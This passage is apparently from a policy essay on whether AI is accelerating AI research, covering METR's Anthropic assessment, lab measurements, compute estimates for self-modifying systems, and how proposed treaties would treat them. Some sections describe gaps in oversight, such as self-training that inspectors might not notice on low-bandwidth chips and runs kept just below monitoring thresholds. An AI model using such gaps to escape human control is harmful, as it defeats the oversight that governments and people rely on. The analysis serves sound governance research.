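The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities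 filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles to four units and training runs still contribute one, better methods must contribute three, so methods must improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute twice as much as training runs, the factor is 2.5.

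Finding better methods takes labour and also compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight,

pace of new methods = constant × √(labour × experiment compute).

Tripling the pace without extra compute then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply research labour by about four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her guess for the present multiplier to about ten. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The match is suggestive, but self-reports are weak evidence, and her estimate depends heavily on how much weight the model gives to compute.

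Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiment compute would not have stayed the same. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more compute to test them. He finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if labour has a weight of 0.55, compute has a weight of 0.45, and compute grows in step with labour. AI's share partly depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the acceleration might not have happened without AI, even though much of it came directly from compute.

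Another possible explanation doesn't involve help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out after METR's assessment came out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025. Both companies might have had the same one-time gain from reasoning training, but Anthropic got it later. METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025 leaves some room for this explanation. Future scores could help decide the question, because a one-time change in training should lead to a new steady pace, while growing help from AI could make the pace keep rising.

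### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's measurements

OpenAI mainly measures what its agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

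OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) updates these measurements. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, and that OpenAI says people remain central to AI development.

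Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

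In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true: if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same. But the October report included measurements and the interview remark did not, so the report is better evidence about the pace, at least up to October.

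### Why the figures are hard to compare

| Organisation | Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 |
| Anthropic | About 4 times | Research staff's estimates of their own output | Working without AI |
| METR | 1.9 times | Growth in a capability index for Anthropic's models | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| OpenAI | 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete unaided | 23% in March 2026 |
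| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up | The pace of progress in its own AI | Its earlier trend |

The figures in the table describe different stages of the work, and a large gain at one stage can lead to a smaller gain overall. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole job takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, so it gets done about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time, the whole job would be only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit because human review of code has become a bottleneck. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the pace of progress, since it is high at both Anthropic and Google.

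OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers give them harder tasks as they improve, the rate can stay flat while the agents become much more useful. The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and an AI system classified the tasks.

Capability indexes come closest to measuring progress itself, but each company uses its own, and the results depend on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Most of the benchmarks use tasks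 with clear answers, so a doubling on the index may not mean a doubling in usefulness on messier work.

### An indirect loop with a larger effect

The systems in earlier sections change themselves directly, some of them at every step. The laboratories' loop takes months because it requires researchers' decisions, a large amount of code and a new training run.

AI that speeds up the making of its successors has a much larger reported effect than AI that modifies itself. VeLO lost its advantage on large models, and coding agents that rewrote their own harness gained little when the underlying model was already strong. None of the self-modifying systems has measurably changed the pace of frontier AI. METR's estimate, however, concerns the overall progress of one of the leading developers.

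The indirect loop probably has more effect because it can change much more. A self-training optimizer can adjust only the parameters of a rule whose form people chose. Laboratory agents can work on data, architecture, chip-level code, training methods and tests, and the next training run can combine all the improvements that people accept. The indirect loop's main limits are compute and human judgement. People can also revise their goals when a measure proves misleading.

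Like Google's 2021 experiment, METR's estimate lacks a comparison run, in this case a year of Anthropic working without AI, so METR has to infer AI's contribution from a change over time. That contribution could be much smaller than the headline figure. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI has raised Anthropic's pace by about 20%. With a factor of 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, the same share gives 5%.

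## What proposed bans say, and which of these systems they would catch

AI has probably had its largest effect on the pace of progress through the laboratories' loop, which doesn't require any system to change itself. Depending on its wording, a ban on self-improving AI could therefore miss that loop and still catch a small network that adjusts its own weights. Four proposals differ widely in their wording. Two are draft treaties that mainly limit computing power, one is a plan that would stop AIs from improving AIs, and one is a statement by scientists. None has legal force.

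### What each text restricts

The most detailed text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To prevent ASI, the draft limits both training and research.

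The training limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. The limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, is 10^23. A training run is any process that optimizes an AI's parameters with gradients or "other search/learning methods", so the limits apply whether a person, another program or the model itself does the optimizing.

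Article VIII of the draft limits research on better methods for training general-purpose AI if those methods would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. It also limits research on more efficient AI chips and on ways of training outside monitored facilities. It does not limit research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

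The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes the models more capable or AI development more efficient, however small the gain. Its Article II counts optimizers, architectures and training algorithms among these methods, but leaves out anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

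Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also put the ceiling at 10^24 operations, but would require countries to prohibit possessing and using systems above it as well as developing them. Systems above 10^21 would need safeguards such as outside audits. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be illegal however little computing they used.

The treaty also defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in AI techniques that makes advanced AI cheaper or faster to develop, or makes AI more capable. Almost every successful system in the earlier sections would fit this definition, from a faster optimizer to a better harness for a coding agent. But none of the treaty's obligations uses the term, so making an algorithmic improvement would not in itself break the treaty. Miotti treats algorithmic progress as a reason to review the thresholds every year.

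*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions, as worded in a discussion below its announcement, is "No AIs improving other AIs". A co-author explains there that the underlying policy covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization, and exempts software that people write. A neural network is a found system because gradient descent found its weights, but the optimizer Adam is not, because people wrote it.

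The IDAIS statement from the first section, which scientists issued in Beijing in 2024, is the only one of the four to restrict self-improvement as such. Its rule that no AI system should "copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The statement does not define "improve" or "itself".

Other proposals would require disclosure instead of imposing a ban. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automating AI research.

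### The computing limits applied to the experiments

The number of operations in a run is

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization,

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. Large language models often reach 30% to 50% in training. Small models usually use the hardware less well, so 10% is a reasonable guess for learned optimizers.

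Google's 2021 population ran on 500,000 CPU cores for ten days, or 864,000 seconds. Suppose each core can do 80 billion operations per second, which is 32 per clock cycle at 2.5 gigahertz. The estimate is then

500,000 × 864,000 × (8 × 10^10) × 0.1 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21.

This is about a third of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The run would reach that level at 29% utilization. It could not have come near the ceiling of 10^24 operations, because even at full speed the cluster would have done only 3.5 × 10^22.

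VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months. If each chip had a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second, as Google's TPU v3 does, the estimate is

4,000 × (2.6 × 10^6) × (1.23 × 10^14) × 0.1 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23.

VeLO would therefore have needed approval, even at a utilization of 1%. It is less clear whether it could have been illegal. It would pass the ceiling of 10^24 operations at a utilization of 78% on TPU v3 chips, or 35% on the faster TPU v4. The Celo2 paper puts VeLO at ten times the compute of GPT-3, which implies about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the ceiling. But performing that many in 4,000 chip-months would require an average of 300 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is more than the peak speed of a TPU v4. The paper's comparison probably reflects the computing time VeLO used, not the operations it performed.

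The table puts other experiments on the same scale. Those marked "at most" assume that the chips ran at full speed throughout.

| Experiment | Assumptions | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber's self-modifying networks | A million runs of 1,000 steps, 10,000 weights, 10 operations per weight | 10^14 |
| Celo2 | 4.5 hours on one H100 chip | At most 1.6 × 10^19 |
| Ten optimizers meta-trained with the ELO method | 70 hours on one H100 chip | At most 2.5 × 10^20 |
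| The 2022 weight matrix, one model | A month on a GPU with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second | At most 3.2 × 10^20 |
| Hope, largest version | 6 operations for each of 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens | 7.8 × 10^20 |
| Google's 2020 optimizer | 60,000 cores for a month, 10% utilization | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Google's 2021 population | 500,000 cores for ten days, 10% utilization | 3.5 × 10^21 |
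| VeLO training a simpler optimizer | 4,000 TPUs for three days, 10% utilization | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months, 10% utilization | 1.3 × 10^23 |

For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training the language model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The self-referential weight matrix is at least 30 times below the threshold for approval, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks are about a hundred million times below it.

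The rows for Celo2 and ELO matter most for a future ban because meta-training a learned optimizer now takes so little compute that someone could train ten with less than a thirtieth of the amount that requires approval. MIRI's draft also puts chip clusters under monitoring, but only those with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of exactly 16 could train all ten in under five hours. A rule based on compute would have caught the self-training experiments of 2022 but would miss a low-compute repeat of the 2021 experiment.

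The results also depend on how a treaty counts operations. Miotti's draft counts only 32-bit operations, but most large models now train with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so the draft, taken literally, would leave out most of their training. MIRI's draft counts either the total or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, the 2021 run's total doubles to 7 × 10^21, and the run would need approval at a utilization of only 15%.

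It is also debatable whether the 2021 experiment was one run or ten, because it produced ten optimizers, each with its own parameters. They used an average of 3.5 × 10^20 operations each, so they pass Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21 only if they are counted together.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another plan, which would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above 10^23 operations and would allow nobody to exceed 2.5 × 10^25. By the estimate above, only that laboratory could have trained VeLO under this plan.

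### Which systems each text would catch

The table shows how the texts apply to the five kinds of system. "Allowed" means the text would not restrict the system at the sizes researchers have tried.

| System | Scher and colleagues, training limits | Scher and colleagues, research limits | Miotti | *A Narrow Path* | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training optimizers | VeLO needs approval, cheaper ones allowed | Depends on the expected gain | Largest runs need safeguards | Banned | Contested |
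| Self-referential weight matrix | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Contested | Contested |
| Gödel machine | Allowed | Contested | Allowed below human level | Contested | Banned |
| Self-editing coding agents | Allowed | Contested | Banned if the language model is above 10^24 | Probably banned | Contested |
| Laboratories' research agents | Agents allowed, new frontier models banned | Banned if they work on restricted topics | Banned | Banned | Allowed while people approve and assist |

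No system would be treated the same way under every proposal. The treaties with the strictest limits on AI development would mostly not restrict systems that literally modify themselves. The laboratories' agents, which mostly do not modify themselves, would face the broadest restrictions.

**Self-training optimizers.** MIRI's research limits depend on how large an improvement would be, so regulators would have to judge its size before anyone had run the experiment. That could be hard. VeLO's speed-ups on small models might count as dramatic, but they did not carry over to large ones. The website's wording avoids this difficulty by covering any gain in efficiency, but it would also restrict work on Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that has nothing to do with self-improvement.

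*A Narrow Path* uses a different test, under which training a language model with Muon would be legal because people wrote Muon. Training the same model with Celo2 would be illegal because a found system would be improving another AI, even though the two optimizers gave almost the same result in their closest comparison.

MIRI's training limits are also stricter for continuing to train a model than for training a successor. If VeLO kept training its own parameters, that would count as post-training, which is capped at 10^23 FLOP, whereas the cap for training a new optimizer from random parameters is 10^24 FLOP. A project as large as the original VeLO falls between these limits, so it would be illegal if VeLO were training itself further but could be approved if VeLO were training a replacement.

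**The weight matrix.** Read literally, the Narrow Path plan's "No AIs improving other AIs" would not cover an AI that improves only itself. This gap is probably unintended. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview about the plan, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, has a segment called "Against self-improving AI".

Whether the Beijing statement would ban the matrix depends partly on how often people have to approve its changes. The researchers approved each experiment as a whole, and if that is enough, the matrix is allowed. If every change needs approval, someone would have had to approve about 1,700 changes a second in the video-game tests. The matrix also loses its changes when an episode ends, so it's debatable whether it improves itself at all.

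Under MIRI's definition of a training run, using a network like Hope could count as training it, because Hope takes gradient steps on its internal memories whenever it reads a text. Each text is a tiny run by itself, but regulators might add up all the use of one model. A version of Hope with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^11 operations per token and would reach 10^22 operations after 50 billion tokens, which a popular chatbot could process quickly. Among other methods, Scher and colleagues suggest giving chips only slow connections, which as of 2025 are enough for running a model but not for large-scale training. Hope might run well on such chips while changing its own weights, so inspectors might not notice the training.

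Of these designs, the Gödel machine most closely matches what the Beijing statement would prohibit, because it rewrites itself without human approval whenever it proves that the change would be an improvement. The computing limits would hardly affect it, because its first program would take very little computing to write. MIRI's draft also describes parameters as settings of a neural network, which a classic Gödel machine need not contain. Both treaties prohibit superintelligence itself, so they would cover a Gödel machine that became capable enough, but by then it might be too late to enforce them.

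The research limits are less clear. The website's version restricts all research into AI beyond machine learning, including Gödel machines. MIRI's later draft allows its research limits to extend to other kinds of AI, and the drafters mention genetic algorithms and older, logic-based AI as candidates. But they would restrict these only if the research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work.

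*A Narrow Path* exempts the machine's first program because people wrote it. It's unclear whether a rewrite the machine found by searching for proofs would count as a found system. The policy would apply more clearly if the machine used a neural network to search for proofs, as a modern version probably would.

**Coding agents.** The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its harness without changing any model's weights. A harness is not a training method, so MIRI's research limits do not list it, and the website's definitions exclude methods like prompting. But the drafters write in their notes on Article VIII that the ban would need to cover advances in algorithms for inference (running a finished model). By that standard, a better harness should count if the gain is large enough. The wording allows this because it introduces its list of restricted research with "includes".

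An agent that edits its model's weights, as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did, is doing post-training by search, but it would still be far below the limits. At about two operations per parameter per token, the model would have to process roughly 185 billion tokens before it needed approval.

Miotti's treaty would ban many coding agents because their language models took too much computing to train, whether or not the agents modify themselves. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025. Their own draft would let people keep using these models.

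The Beijing statement applies if a change to the harness counts as the system improving itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the system as AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. A stricter reading would count only an AI that creates a complete, improved copy of itself. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that no AI can yet do this, although AI can optimize small parts of its own software, so under that reading the statement would catch no system that exists today.

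**The laboratories' agents.** MIRI's draft requires countries to prevent banned research by any entity on their territory, so a company could not avoid the ban by having AI do the work. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, which seems feasible when the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by the drafters' estimate. But agents now do so much of the work that a small team could get a lot of research done without ever being interviewed, which makes the ban harder to enforce.

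The drafters anticipated this problem. Their draft concentrates on training because, they wrote, models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model could already automate much of AI development, they argued, a treaty would also have to control what models are used for. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, suggests that this condition is at least close to being met. An agreement signed now would probably need those extra controls, which the drafters expect to be more invasive.

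The Beijing statement, by contrast, would allow nearly everything the laboratories do now. Their agents help create more capable AI systems, but people approve the work and take part in it. That could change as agents do more by themselves, though an agent that can finish a task of a few hours alone is still far from being able to create a new model without human help.

### Why the drafters chose broad wording

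Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting computing power instead, because it is easier to measure. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it anyway.

Better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on computing. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations could do what one of 10^24 does now after a little more than four years. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed would fall to a ninth each year, and the same change would take about two years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough, and the drafters doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

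Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer architecture alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, and a jump like this would give a treaty's enforcers little warning. They also worry that other kinds of AI may need far less computing than neural networks do. A ban on machine learning alone could encourage researchers to develop something that the definitions did not cover.

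For these reasons, MIRI's draft restricts improvement in general and does not mention self-improvement. A treaty that limits computing would be much less effective if training became a hundred times more efficient, whether people or an AI made the discovery.

Broad wording has drawbacks, which the drafters partly acknowledge. They say their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and simple image recognition. Critics of *A Narrow Path* raised a similar objection in the discussion of its announcement. One argued that a ban on AIs improving AIs would be too unpopular to pass or, if watered down, too weak to be useful. The author who replied said that the exemption for human-written software kept the burden small, because the rule would affect only a very small part of AI activity. The critic answered that nearly every useful AI system, including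 ChatGPT, is a found system. The rule would be more disruptive now, because AI writes most of the code at several leading laboratories, and a strict version would take these tools away from anyone who works on AI.

### Approval and revision

MIRI's draft leaves many of the hard cases to an international technical body. The body's research division would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. It could later change these restrictions, for example to cover harnesses. The drafters compare this to American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated information about atomic weapons as secret by default and let an agency decide on exceptions. The technical body could also exempt particular activities, such as safety tests or self-driving cars, from the training limits.

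The rules for approval differ between the two versions. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* lets a developer go ahead if the international agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. The later draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could stop any run above 10^22 operations on the other's territory. The inspectors would also check the code against the list of approved techniques. A new learned optimizer would not be on the list at first, so nobody could use it in a run of that size until the technical body added it.

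The head of the technical body could lower a threshold or widen the research ban immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. MIRI's *Summary* adds that basic changes to the treaty would need an amendment, and that the members would hold a review conference every three years. At the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a given amount of computing would become 27 times as effective in three years, so the thresholds would have to change between conferences. Miotti's treaty provides for a conference every year and would also let a future agency adjust the thresholds.

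Both treaties could also be relaxed. Miotti's agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until a research field has had years of success at solving alignment problems and there is strong protection against misuse. They expect this could take decades.

The Beijing statement includes approval in the rule itself and does not require an agency to grant it. But it does not say who must approve, so a company could approve its own system's improvements.

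## What a definition of self-improvement should track

The proposals treat the same systems differently partly because "self-improvement" combines several properties that don't always occur together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some writers use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The table compares the main cases on five properties.

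| System | What it changes | What people fix | What gets better | Measured gain | Does each round help the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2021 population | Ten optimizers change one another | Tasks, loss, network form, selection rule | Training of small models | Beat tuned Adam on its own training tasks | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| 2022 weight matrix | Its own weights, until the episode ends | Update equations, outer training with Adam | The current game or image task | Game score of 20.0, against 15.3 without self-modification | No, the changes disappear |
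| Qwen model with 27 billion parameters | Its own stored weights | Practice problems, some layers, ban on gradients | Mathematics | 57.2% to 63.8% | Nobody has tested this |
| Hyperagents | Copies of its own code | Language model, tasks, scoring | Several tasks, and improving other agents | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot | Yes, but progress levelled off |
| Gödel machine | Its own code, including the proof searcher | Hardware, first axioms and utility function | Anything, in principle | None, since nobody has built one | Possible in principle |
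| Laboratories' research agents | Successor models | Goals, approval, computing budget | Most of AI development | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic, partly due to AI | Probably, but the strength is disputed |

### Each property as a legal criterion

A law could test for any of these properties. If its purpose is to stop AI from becoming powerful faster than people can control it, each test alone would cover some harmless systems and miss some important ones.

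A ban on systems that change themselves would cover the 2022 weight matrix, whose changes to itself are erased when a game ends, but not Anthropic's agents, which write code for the next model without changing their own weights. A company could also easily avoid the ban by keeping two copies of a model and having each edit the other.

If the law defined self-improvement by how little of a system people had fixed, it would cover the small pole-balancing networks of Kirsch and Schmidhuber among the first, because the two researchers fixed very little. It would not cover the laboratories, where people still set the goals and approve the results. What people fix also matters more than how much they fix. A small fixed part that includes the off switch and the approval rule gives more protection than a large one made up of layer sizes and training tasks.

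A test of generality would cover Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, because it helps train many kinds of neural network, but it would miss an agent that was good only at speeding up training code. Such an agent could be enough to start a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce most economic value. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to speed itself up. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it could later spread to broad abilities, for example if a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

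The size of the gain is a poor early warning. VeLO was far faster than tuned Adam on small models, yet it could not retrain itself. Coding agents at first looked much weaker. When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. METR dates the doubling of Anthropic's pace from that October. A rule that waited for large gains would therefore have let the process begin.

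The remaining test is compounding, which means that each round of improvement makes the next more productive. This test would cover the hyperagents, which became better at improving agents but soon levelled off. It would miss a single large jump, such as the Transformer, and steady progress that comes from adding more chips. Other rules, such as limits on computing, can deal with those cases, and a minimum scale would exempt small experiments. Compounding is the best of the five tests for a rule about self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to measure.

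### The argument from modest gains

The weak results of self-modifying systems suggest an argument against building a ban around self-reference:

1. Several existing systems literally improve themselves.
2. Their gains are small and bounded.
3. Literal self-reference is therefore not the danger, and a ban should not use it as its definition.

The first premise holds for fewer systems than it may seem. Google's 2020 optimizer trained other networks without changing itself, the weight matrix doesn't keep its changes, and the Gödel machine is only a theoretical design. The clearest examples are the Qwen model that edited its stored weights and the coding agents that rewrote their harnesses. These examples are few and recent, so they are weak evidence of what self-modification can achieve.

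Whether these systems' gains are small depends on the comparison. Metz and colleagues called the average advantage of their 2020 optimizer small but consistent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, however, more than doubled its coding score, a gain that looks small mainly when compared with what a better language model can add.

The claim that the gains are bounded has more support, since several of these loops levelled off or diverged. Cunningham and colleagues give a general reason to expect temporary "growth spurts". A routine that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, whether a person or an AI improves it. When AI speeds up only one part of training, the other parts soon limit the overall speed. But these limits apply to a particular design, and people can raise some of them by choosing a new architecture or harder tasks.

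Even if both premises are true, they show only that self-reference has not been enough to make a system dangerous so far. The argument leaves out a better reason to reject self-reference as a definition: AI has had its largest measured effect in the laboratories without modifying itself. That reason would still apply if someone built a powerful self-modifying system, because a ban would then have to cover both kinds of system.

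A supporter of a ban on self-modification could reply that the gains are small because the methods are immature. There is some evidence for this, since only the largest Qwen model in the experiment managed to improve its own weights. Metz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they expected optimizers that improve themselves to become "important and powerful". This is a good reason not to exempt self-modifying systems, but it doesn't justify singling them out, because a more capable model is also better at building a successor.

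A rule may also need to apply before the gains are large. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which gains can start to compound well before anyone can see progress speeding up. But a ban on self-modification would not help with a loop in which each system builds a better successor. Other rules can take effect early, such as limits on computing power or a requirement that companies report measurements from the start.

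The remaining argument is that a clear rule is easier to enforce. Inspectors can check whether a program has permission to overwrite its own weights far more easily than they can work out whether a company's research gains compound. But the rule is less clear than it looks, because the Hope model changes part of itself whenever it processes text, and a network with fixed weights can use its memory to imitate a self-modifying one.

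A clearer line would depend on what an AI may do without human approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies keep lists of the actions their AI systems may take and the level of human approval each one needs. A law could require a person to approve any change that an AI makes to stored weights, training code or the approval rules themselves. This requirement would apply whether the weights belonged to the same system or to its successor, and inspectors could check compliance by comparing the list with the software's actual access controls.

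### How to tell whether gains compound

Suppose one round of improvement makes a system 10% better at AI research, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the improvement levels off near 21%, however many rounds follow. If each round gains more than the last, it does not level off. The table shows the total gain under four patterns that all start with 10%.

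| Gain in each round | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 10% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| 10% divided by the number of the round | 10% | 19% | 25% | 33% |
| 10% every time | 10% | 33% | 61% | 159% |
| A tenth larger than the previous gain | 10% | 37% | 78% | 336% |

Shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as they do in the second row, although the total there takes about 620 rounds to reach 100%. The first two rows differ by only about one percentage point after three rounds, and METR's estimates for Anthropic vary far too much to detect a difference that small.

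To count as self-improvement, a gain must be in the ability to produce the next round of gains, so a higher score on a coding test is not enough. The measurement must also account for extra staff and chips, or any company that hired more people or bought more chips could appear to have compounding gains. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing. By this definition, a steady 10% gain per round is ordinary exponential growth, not an acceleration, if the rounds are equally long.

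Burtsev expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, similar to the one for an infectious disease:

R = χ · a / σ.

Here a is how much a small step in AI capability could raise the productivity of AI research. χ is the share of this benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training. σ is how much harder the same step makes further progress. An extra improvement grows over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

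Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a step in capability could raise research productivity by 20%, half of the benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 12% harder. R is then 0.5 × 20 / 12, or 0.83. If the company speeds up its reviews so that 70% of the benefit reaches the next model, R rises to 1.17. The AI is no more capable than before, so a legal threshold based on a model's abilities would miss the change.

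Compounding can also be slow at first. In Burtsev's model, an extra improvement can multiply by at most R in each development cycle. With an R of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the improvement takes more than three and a half years to double, however fast the research goes.

An R below 1 does not guarantee safety either. In one of Burtsev's simulations, feedback that always stayed below the threshold still shortened the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. In the most extreme scenario, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence shrank from 72 years to under six months. Burtsev chose the settings to illustrate different patterns and does not present the dates as forecasts.

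Under this model, assessing companies one at a time may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 from their own work, and each also benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.3. Neither compounds alone, but the pair has an R of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

### An estimate from public data

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with a benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research inputs. They set it at 1 because efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The second is the extra research effort from one more index point. The third is the index points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5. The product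 exceeds 1 if each index point adds more than about 15% to research effort (1 / 6.5).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released with Claude Code. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as the company's staff poll suggested, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

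This conclusion could easily change. The 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points, each of those points added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold itself could also be lower, because published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5 to 10 times. If efficiency grows 10 times a year and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% under the same formula, and even the 9% average is above it.

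Other errors would shift the result in the opposite direction. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because research also depends on computing. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't settle the question, since computing for experiments may have grown too.

### What a regulator would need to know

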